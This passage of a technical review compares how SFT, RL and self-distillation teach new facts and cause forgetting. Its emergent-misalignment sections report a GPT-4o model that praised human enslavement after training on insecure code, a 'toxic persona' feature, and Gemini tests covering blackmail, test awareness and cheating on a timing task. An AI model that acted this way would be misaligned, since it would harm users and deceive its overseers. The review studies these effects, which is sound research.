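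However, "write insecure code when asked for code" is also a short description, and it fits the examples just as well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) examined why models don't learn only this narrow behaviour. According to Puri and Prakash's summary, a model can learn it if a KL penalty discourages other changes, but for a weight change of a given size, the general solution reaches a lower loss and is less sensitive to small disturbances. The simplest solution for a model therefore depends on what its weights already contain, and may not be the one that takes the fewest words to describe.

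Pretraining seems to have supplied the harmful trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues decomposed GPT-4o's activations into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, could make the original model misaligned, and weakening it could largely restore alignment in misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents in which stories about villains, domination and harmful agents recurred.

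Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that one general persona explains the effect. They measured how far 822 real user prompts lay from the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts. But they also rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content, which cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. This suggests that the trait a model learns is tied partly to the form of the examples, as facts are in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

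Most knowledge that a developer wants to add lies between a pure rule and a pure list. "City 50337 is Paris" is an arbitrary fact, but once a model has learned it, everything the model had already learned about Paris applies to the code name. Aurelius Vance doesn't correspond to anyone the model has already learned about. The model can infer from "marine biologist" that he has probably studied fish or algae, but it has to learn his birth year from the training data.

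### Gemini's behaviour before and after RL

Evidence from commercial models also suggests that SFT can set broad behaviour. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through the later stages, including RL.

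Across several tests, the SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones, which the team had not expected. The team measured how often the models made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas and how often they recognised that they were in a test. It counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. In another test, the models had to speed up a program and could cheat on the timing. The team also used automatic graders to check responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts for unwanted behaviour.

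The Gemini result shows that a large amount of RL can leave a disposition nearly unchanged. Gemini's SFT data is broad, so the result is not another case of narrow training with wide effects. The team warns against applying it to other model families or future versions of Gemini. In OLMo 3 7B, by contrast, refusals to write biographies became far more common after SFT, mostly during preference tuning.

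The experiment also can't show that SFT alone created the behaviour, since the team credits pretraining and SFT together. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind calls the SFT examples "rollouts", so models must have written at least some of them. If those models had been trained with RL, part of what Gemini learned in SFT could have come from that earlier training.

### Wanted and unwanted generalisation

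The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code went on to praise the enslavement of humanity. If generalisation is measured only by how broadly training changes behaviour, this model generalised better than one that learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. Broader generalisation is therefore not always desirable. The developer has to decide where the lesson should apply, and neither the SFT loss nor an ordinary reward for correct answers includes that decision.

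Nearly all generalisation is welcome when a model learns a rule such as $x-1$, but facts should generalise more selectively. A model that learns that Vance is Canadian should be able to use this in any wording or inference about him, but should not become more inclined to call other marine biologists Canadian. Kaplan and colleagues observed such unwanted generalisation when learning the countries of invented towns damaged a model's knowledge of real towns. The effects of mathematical training can also spread too far, as when long reasoning made Ren and colleagues' model more willing to meet harmful requests. Conversely, beliefs implanted with synthetic documents can fail to influence behaviour where the developer wants them to.

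Developers can limit the spread, though usually with some drawback. Schreiber and Goldstein could not choose among checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the coding task. Another method, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts so that they account for the bad behaviour, much as the educational framing did. In work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, this method reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back.

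Google DeepMind's follow-up reports that filtering bad examples out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that the SFT-only Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. If the evidence for a trait is spread thinly across many examples rather than concentrated in a few, a filter that looks for open displays of the trait will leave most of that evidence in the data.

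## Forgetting, and how far each method moves the model

To use a new fact, a model needs abilities it already had. If the training that taught it the dates in Aurelius Vance's biography also damaged its arithmetic, it will get his age on becoming director wrong, and an evaluator may mistake the error for a failure to generalise.

Fine-tuning on new documents can greatly weaken a model's existing skills. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by next-token prediction on 5,000 invented news stories. Its accuracy on questions about the stories rose from 15.5 to 40.9 per cent, but its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 49.9 to 24.5 per cent, and its instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8. Across the four models in the study, the skills that had improved most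 in post-training generally declined most. Fine-tuning on documents seems to move a model partway back towards its base version.

### Less forgetting at equal accuracy

RL appears to cause much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three new tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. A method can appear to forget little simply because it has learned little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best results at equal accuracy on the new task. They measured the language model's forgetting on six tests of existing abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming, and the robot model's forgetting on opening and closing drawers.

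As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed, even though training included no KL penalty. The SFT models improved only by losing earlier abilities. This loss was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss elsewhere. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent it. However, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, so the two methods differed in the source of their training text as well as in their objective.

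Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence of the starting model from the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting among the language models. Measuring the divergence requires no data from the old tasks, so a developer can track it during training.

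A toy experiment gave a tighter fit, at 96 per cent. The researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The network answered with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. SFT trained it on one arbitrary solution, such as 0 for all even digits and 1 for all odd ones, while RL rewarded every correct answer.

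Suppose the network is shown a 4 and starts by giving each of the five even digits a probability of 18 per cent. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd digits and keeping the even ones in equal proportion. The divergence of the trained network from the starting one is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11. Always answering 0 is just as accurate, but the divergence is $-\log 0.18$, or 1.71. RL tends towards the first solution because it reinforces whichever correct answers the network already gives.

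When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's own answers and trained it on them with SFT, the network forgot even less than with RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this experiment, forgetting depended on which correct answers the network learned, and the reward mattered only because it led to a good choice of answers.

They also prove that under idealised conditions, which neural networks don't fully meet, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate model that diverges least from the starting one. The proof concerns the divergence of the trained model from the starting model, although the opposite direction predicted forgetting better. This mismatch hardly matters in the toy experiment, where the two directions explained 93 and 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting, respectively. Changes in the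 weights or internal activations explained at most 58 per cent.

### A model with two clusters of answers

The result is surprising because, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Retaining by Doing*, one would expect RL to forget more than SFT. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which is that of the target from the model. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which allows a model to settle on a few good answers and drop the rest.

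A small example shows how the reverse can happen. Suppose a model's answers form two clusters, with a share $\beta$ of ordinary prose and a share $1-\beta$ of solutions to a card game. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse models of this kind. If the clusters don't overlap and the model's solutions are already perfect, the forward divergence for SFT on solutions alone is

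$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

This is 1.39 when three quarters of the answers are prose, 0.69 when half are, and zero only when the prose has disappeared. SFT therefore continues to drain the old cluster after the model has nothing left to learn. If RL aims at a target that contains a share $\alpha$ of prose, it minimises

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, this is zero when three quarters of the answers are prose and 0.14 when half are, so RL leaves the old cluster alone.

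The comparison is uneven because RL's target includes the prose and SFT's data doesn't. Replay, which mixes old material into the training data, also protects against forgetting in SFT. If a share $\lambda$ of the examples is prose, the best $\beta$ is $\lambda$.

Chen and colleagues simulated learning with bell-shaped clusters. When the model had to move its only cluster, the forward divergence (SFT) lost 64 per cent of the overlap with the old answers and the reverse divergence (RL) lost 70 per cent. When the model had a separate cluster for new answers, which they consider closer to a real language model, SFT lost 12 per cent of the overlap, while RL moved the new cluster and left the old one largely intact. But RL also began to forget when the target was further from the new cluster, as it is for a fact the model never states.

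### Which part of RL protects old abilities

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the arithmetic game Countdown. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, the first number is the gain on the trained task in percentage points, and the second is the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. A negative loss is an improvement.

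| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

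REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, weights each answer by its reward without calculating an advantage, so wrong answers with a reward of 0 contribute nothing. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. On-policy data is therefore the most likely cause of the low forgetting.

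Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion on their chemistry task. Training only on correct answers freshly sampled from the model preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT. Lai and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, instead credit the way RL selects its updates. They trained a model for images and text on several tasks in turn, and RL preserved performance on the earlier tasks while SFT did not.

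To limit forgetting, the training answers have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model. *RL's Razor* proves that, of all the distributions that are always correct, the distribution of such answers is the closest to the starting model, so learning it should cause little forgetting. Yet after this training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. The model probably fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from, because it made two passes over at most five answers per question. In the Qwen models, sampling new answers at the start of each pass largely prevented the forgetting.

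These experiments also weaken the case for KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across methods and tasks in the smaller models. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9. Countdown answers may be longer and so accumulate more divergence, in which case values from different tasks are not comparable.

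On-policy training can also cause forgetting within the task being taught. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the better-than-average answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the final success rate was below the best rate during training. Shuffling reduced the average fall for Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics from 7.9 points to 3.6, and raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 51.9 to 59.4 per cent. In RL, the model's own changes determine which problems and answers it learns from next, so it may stop training on a solution it still needs. Replaying earlier successes reduced this forgetting in RL runs too.

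### A task chosen to be new

Pretraining already covers mathematics and chemistry, so a model trained further on them might forget little because it has little to change. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) chose a task they believed was absent from pretraining. They cut a photograph into nine pieces, shuffled them, and asked a model for each piece's original position. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved none of the test puzzles and placed pieces about as accurately as random guessing.

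They trained two smaller Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, with RL and with three kinds of SFT data. The first kind contained only answers, the second added reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answer, and the third consisted of correct responses from the RL-trained model. The table gives results for the 3-billion model before the slash and the 7-billion model after it, with accuracy in per cent.

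| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Finding a described object | Reading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 / 0 | 88.8 / 90.0 | 92.8 / 94.4 |
| RL | 27,360 / 27,360 | 66 / 75 | 88.4 / 89.4 | 91.5 / 94.4 |
| SFT, answers only | 200 / 400 | 53 / 80 | 6.1 / 32.9 | 81.6 / 67.1 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 / 4,100 | 70 / 78 | 74.2 / 52.5 | 90.3 / 92.1 |
| SFT, RL model's responses | 2,670 / 3,000 | 70 / 81 | 84.6 / 81.4 | 89.8 / 93.5 |

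SFT on answers alone taught the puzzles in a few hundred steps but nearly destroyed the smaller model's ability to find objects. RL took tens of thousands of steps but preserved almost all existing abilities. With the same settings, SFT on the RL-trained model's responses caused far less forgetting than SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, so most of the difference came from the data.

Some of the apparent forgetting comes from answering in the wrong format. A puzzle answer is a list of digits, and after SFT on answers alone, the models often gave such a list when asked for an object's coordinates. The larger model fell from 86.2 to 16.3 per cent on a test of yes-or-no questions. A score so far below chance suggests that the model gave unusable answers rather than lost the ability, as with the SFT models that Huan and colleagues tested.

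RL could teach these models a task they seemed unable to do at all because the reward gave credit for each correctly placed piece, which a model often earns by guessing. A reward for complete solutions alone would almost never have started the learning, since a random arrangement of nine pieces is right once in 362,880 attempts. Recalling a name, such as that of Vance's deputy, offers no comparable partial credit. The test puzzles were also new, so the models had learned a skill rather than a set of facts.

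In a further experiment, Zhang, Dong and colleagues separated the reasoning from the answer. After a single pass of RL, the model still solved fewer than 5 per cent of the puzzles. They took the reasoning it wrote at that stage, attached the correct answers, and used SFT to train the original model on the result. It learned the puzzles and preserved its old abilities about as well as with RL. Training on the model's own text can therefore reduce forgetting even when the answers come from elsewhere.

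### Whether staying close means generalising better

RL keeps the model closer to its starting point, which partly explains why it generalises better on abilities the model already had, since a model that has lost less will score higher on other subjects. Staying close doesn't imply better generalisation of a newly taught fact. Suppose one model answers "2008" only to the exact question used in training, and another gives the year of Vance's appointment correctly in every wording. The second has generalised better, but it has changed more of its answers about Vance, so it is further from the starting model on those questions. Closeness also had a limited effect on how well models generalised rules, since Lin, Sang and colleagues found that varied prompts helped SFT models more than penalties for moving away from the starting point.

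A new fact requires a minimum change, which is easy to calculate. Let $z$ be the probability of the right answer before training and $a$ its probability afterwards. According to a formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), the divergence of the starting model from the trained model is at least

$$z\log\frac{z}{a}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-a}.$$

Swapping $z$ and $a$ gives the minimum in the other direction. A model reaches both minima by making the right answers more likely without changing the relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones. The table shows how far the model must move to raise the probability of the right answer to 90 per cent.

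| Probability before training | Trained model from starting model | Starting model from trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 2.29 |
| One in a million | 12.11 | 2.30 |

Teaching the model an unknown fact produces a KL divergence over three times as large as teaching a fact it already states 1 per cent of the time, when measured in the direction that RL minimises in the proof. In the direction that best predicted forgetting, the two divergences are almost the same. That direction averages over the starting model's answers, which rarely include the new one, so it mainly measures how much rarer the old answers have become.

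No training method can go below these minima. In the digit experiment, RL forgot less because it could choose among many correct answers, but there is only one correct answer to when Vance became director. The choice of method can still affect the wording around "2008" and any reasoning before it, but it can't find another correct year that the model already gave a higher probability. A strong KL penalty would stop the model from learning the year. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves a similar limit for planning, where a KL penalty preserves variety but holds back valid steps that had a low probability under the base model.

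However, the minimum applies only to questions about the fact. The damage to other answers depends on how far the effects of learning the fact spread.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this spread with 1,320 short texts, taught to models one at a time. After learning a text that presented vermilion as the colour of joy, the model was also more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion. The less probable the key word had been in its context before training, the more it spread. Words with a probability above about one in a thousand spread little. New facts usually fall below that level, so they are the material most likely to affect unrelated answers.

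A model can learn the fact with less of this spread. Sun and colleagues reduced it by 50 to 95 per cent with two changes to ordinary next-token training, and the models still learned the texts. One added intermediate steps to the text to lead up to the surprising word, and the other discarded the largest weight updates. Neither used a reward or on-policy data.

The evidence that staying close to the original model limits forgetting is also weakest for factual training. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether KL divergence on the new documents predicted losses in mathematics and instruction following. Across two models and two sets of documents, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, so in some cases models that moved further forgot less. They also had models rephrase the news stories before training on them, which left the facts as unlikely under the model as before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct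 still fell to 28.3 per cent in mathematics and 63.9 per cent in instruction following, about the same as with the original text.

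## Learning new facts from the model's own wording

Training a model on its own recent text protects its earlier abilities, even without a reward. However, that text doesn't contain the new facts. A model that can't name the year Aurelius Vance became director can easily do so with his biography in its prompt. Self-distillation uses this difference by making the model with the source in its prompt the teacher and the same model without the source the student.

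### Self-distillation fine-tuning

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The student receives a question $x$ and writes an answer. The teacher receives the same question plus a demonstration $c$, which for factual training consists of the source article and a worked answer. The teacher then processes the student's answer, rather than writing its own, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

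Suppose the student writes "Vance became director in 2005". Up to the word "in", the student and teacher assign similar probabilities to each token, so training changes little. For the year, the teacher assigns nearly all the probability to "2008", and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. Distillation therefore supplies the right year even though the student never wrote it, whereas a reward would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

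The loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_\phi(y\mid x,c)}\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the teacher's weights, a moving average of the student's. A teacher with fixed weights gave worse results because it did not benefit from what the student had learned, and a teacher with the student's current weights made training unstable. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents the same idea in a form that also allows the teacher to be a different model.

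### The loss as an implicit reward

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues show that SDFT can be read as RL with a reward that nobody has to write. They start from RL with a KL penalty that holds the new model close to the current one, $P_k$. Lambert's formula for the best attainable model, $P^{\star}$, applies here with $P_k$ in place of the fixed starting model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log P^{\star}(y\mid x)-\log P_k(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

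Normally $P^{\star}$ is unknown. The derivation assumes that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is a good approximation to it. After dropping the constants, which do not affect the best policy, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y,c)=\log P(y\mid x,c)-\log P_k(y\mid x).$$

An answer earns a high reward if the demonstration makes it more likely. Suppose the model gives "2008" a probability of 0.001 without the biography and 0.95 with it, and the biography makes every other year 20 times less likely. The reward is then 6.9 for "2008" and −3.0 for any other year. The RL update for this reward is

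$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_k}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x,c)}{P_k(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log P_k(y\mid x)\right],$$

which is the gradient of the loss above with its sign reversed, so increasing the reward and reducing the loss are the same step.

The assumption held up well in a task on software tools. The model solved 42 per cent of the problems without a demonstration and 100 per cent with one. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 for the model conditioned on a demonstration and 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations. The teacher was therefore accurate and still wrote much like the starting model.

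As with Golden-GRPO, this reward doesn't independently check the facts, because it compares two sets of the model's own probabilities. The derivation applies only to the reverse divergence, the direction shown in the loss. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that the forward divergence, from teacher to student, worked best in practice, although their appendix gives the update for the reverse one. Later experiments found that the choice of direction matters a great deal for learning facts.

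### Questions about the disasters of 2025

To test SDFT on new facts, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, such as the Myanmar earthquake and Hurricane Melissa. The articles totalled about 200,000 tokens and covered events that happened after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them, with each question meant to require several pieces of information.

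The researchers scored direct questions both strictly, requiring every detail to be correct, and leniently, accepting answers with some correct information and no errors. The out-of-distribution questions depended on the articles without referring to them directly, for example "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?" The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Direct questions, strict | Direct questions, lenient | Out-of-distribution questions |
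|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token prediction on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT beat SFT by 9 points on direct questions and by 18 on indirect ones, where it nearly matched the model with the article in its prompt. The facts were new and SDFT learned them without a grader, so this is good evidence that a model can learn to use new facts flexibly without an explicit reward.

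However, SDFT used more information than SFT, because its teacher's prompt contained the article as well as the answer. When the prompt contained only the article, strict accuracy fell from 89 to 75 per cent, below SFT's 80. It was lower still when the prompt contained only the answer, which is the information SFT used. SDFT's lead on direct questions therefore depends on the extra material in the teacher's prompt, and training on the student's own text was not enough to produce it. The document baseline was also weak, because the researchers did not have the articles rewritten.

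SDFT also needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens largely prevented this.

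A higher score after self-distillation doesn't always mean that the student has learned what was in the teacher's prompt. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports large gains on competition mathematics even when the teacher's prompt did not contain the correct solution. In some settings, shuffled solutions worked better than the correct ones. Gains that don't depend on learning the prompt's content can't account for the disaster results, because the untrained model answered none of those questions, but they could occur with skills the model already partly has.

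### Who writes the text and which way the loss points

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues attribute SDFT's success to on-policy training. As evidence, they report that the student did worse when trained on text written by the teacher, but they compared the two only on the tool task. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of the text's source separately from that of the KL divergence's direction, using facts that a model can't work out.

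Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits. A question named a table and gave two four-digit numbers, and the model had to look up four digits in the table. The student had learned 20 tables, and the teacher, a copy of the student trained further, had learned another five. A separate test of skill required the student to combine known tables in a branching calculation, after it had learned only to apply them one after another.

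When trained on the student's own text with the reverse divergence, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 10.95 per cent of questions about the new tables and Gemma 2 2B 32.95 per cent. The forward divergence raised these figures to 54.10 and 94.10 per cent. Using the teacher's text with the forward divergence gave almost the same results, 54.05 and 93.00 per cent, which suggests that learning the facts depended heavily on the direction of the loss and little on whose text was used.

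The reason is the same factor that weakens plain RL and dynamic fine-tuning on unlikely answers. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, give the gradient of the reverse divergence with respect to the student's score for a token $a$ as

$$P_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(a)}{P_T(a)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_T)\right],$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher's distribution at that position. For the forward divergence, the gradient is simply $P_\theta(a)-P_T(a)$. With the probabilities from the example above, the forward divergence pushes up the score for "2008" with a strength of 0.949, and the reverse divergence with a strength of 0.0098, about a hundredth as much.

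Tang and Yang's headline figures may understate how much the model learned from the reverse divergence, because an answer counted only if all four digits were right. If a model gets each digit right independently, 10.95 per cent of whole answers corresponds to about 58 per cent of digits, and 54.10 per cent corresponds to about 86 per cent. But a name should be harder to learn than a digit, which has only ten possible values. In a test with 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, a teacher fine-tuned on the answers scored 84.55 per cent. After reverse-divergence distillation from that teacher, the student scored 9.64 per cent, down slightly from 11.25 per cent.

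Training on its own text did help the student learn a skill. In distillation from a teacher that could do branching calculations, a student trained on its own text assigned a higher probability to correct worked solutions in every comparison, and it usually got more answers right. This fits the advantage of on-policy training in reasoning, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes over many steps.

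A student model can struggle to learn a long new fact from its own text. Cho and colleagues taught models random codes that appeared only in the teacher's prompt. If the code is ABCD and the student begins with X, the rest of its answer gives it no practice in writing B after A, so it has to learn the first symbol before it can practise the second. With the forward divergence, training on the student's own text worked for short codes but failed beyond a few dozen tokens, while training on the teacher's text continued to work. On questions about scientific papers, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.390 when trained on its own text with the reverse divergence, 0.442 on the teacher's text with the forward divergence, and 0.485 with ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers.

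*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from the student's own text. The researchers repeated the disaster experiment with Qwen3-4B and used the forward divergence throughout. Training on the teacher's text reached 78 per cent accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens as training on the student's text, but the student's text gave a higher final score. The result may differ from Tang and Yang's because full answers about disasters leave more room for the student to go wrong partway through than a table look-up does.

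Both groups then combined the two sources. The student writes most of each answer, but the teacher is more likely, or certain, to supply the next token where the two strongly disagree. So the teacher supplies the few tokens that state the new fact, and the student words the rest. Cho and colleagues raised the score on scientific papers to 0.558 this way. Talaei and colleagues matched the accuracy of on-policy distillation on the disaster questions with 38 per cent fewer training tokens. After training on chemistry, their method lowered the average score on six general tests by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for on-policy and 6.6 for off-policy distillation.

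### Twenty facts in a row

A model that learns facts one after another must still be able to use the earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They then asked it about the first nineteen. Some questions required the model to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

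| Training for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on one statement in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text, forward divergence | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's text, forward divergence | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's text, reverse divergence | 31% |
| SFT on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Distillation worked better with the student's own text than with the teacher's, but SFT on varied examples worked better than either. The three distillation methods used the same 24 prompts as the varied SFT, but not the answers. Those answers gave the SFT model better training material, because Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, had written them and some stated consequences of the fact.

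How well the model remembered a fact depended more on the variety of later training than on the variety of the training that taught it. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts with repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8 to 9 per cent of the questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. With varied examples, it answered 44 to 48 per cent. The researchers note that repeated statements changed the weights more, which may account for part of the difference.

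When the model could no longer use a fact, it seems to have lost access to the fact more than the fact itself. For facts taught by repetition on which the model failed every question, the statement of the fact typically kept 69 per cent of its rise in log-probability from training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later.

### Mixing two versions of the model

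If unlikely wording causes forgetting, a developer could write the training answers in the model's own words and then use ordinary SFT. *MIXSD* (2026) tests a method that does this one token at a time. One version of the starting model has the fact in its prompt and another has only the question. Both propose the next token of the same unfinished answer. The method takes the uninformed version's token with probability $\lambda$, the mixing rate, and the informed version's token otherwise. It adds that token to the answer and repeats the process. The student then trains on the finished answer $\tilde{y}$ with the SFT loss,

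$$-\sum_t\log P_\theta(\tilde{y}_t\mid x,\tilde{y}_1,\dots,\tilde{y}_{t-1}).$$

At a mixing rate of 0.5, the uninformed version would supply Vance's year half the time and usually get it wrong. To catch these errors, a program checks each answer against the known fact and has the models try again up to ten times, discarding the example if they still fail. If a single token decided whether the answer was correct, all eleven attempts would fail in only one of 2,048 cases. The check selects answers as a reward of 1 or 0 does in rejection fine-tuning, so MixSD avoids RL but still depends on judging whether answers are correct.

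The researchers tested MixSD on KGFACT, a set of questions about invented people, places and organisations and the relations between them. The table shows results for the small version of the set. Recall is the percentage of trained facts that the model can state, and the general score is the average percentage score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In on-policy self-distillation, the student wrote eight answers to each question and learned from a fixed teacher using the forward divergence.

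| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, recall | Qwen3-1.7B, general score | Qwen3-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 5.1 | 99 | 61.8 |
| MixSD, mixing rate 0 | 96 | 8.6 | 100 | 66.7 |
| MixSD, mixing rate 0.3 | 100 | 39.9 | 99 | 70.0 |
| MixSD, mixing rate 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 97 | 72.4 |
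| MixSD, mixing rate 0.7 | 71 | 36.1 | 73 | 70.8 |

With Qwen3-8B, SFT taught every fact but lowered the general score from 72.2 to 46.1 per cent. MixSD at a mixing rate of 0.5 taught 97 per cent of the facts and left the general score at 72.4 per cent. A mixing rate of 0, where the informed version writes the whole answer, gave most of this improvement over SFT. In the smaller model, however, only mixing helped, and on-policy self-distillation did more damage than SFT, so training on a model's own text doesn't reliably protect a small model.

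Recall here means answering the training questions again, so these scores measure memorisation, not generalisation. When there were many facts to learn, the model also learned fewer of them with MixSD than with SFT. After one pass over the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B recalled 16.8 per cent of the answers with SFT and 9.3 per cent with MixSD at a rate of 0.5.

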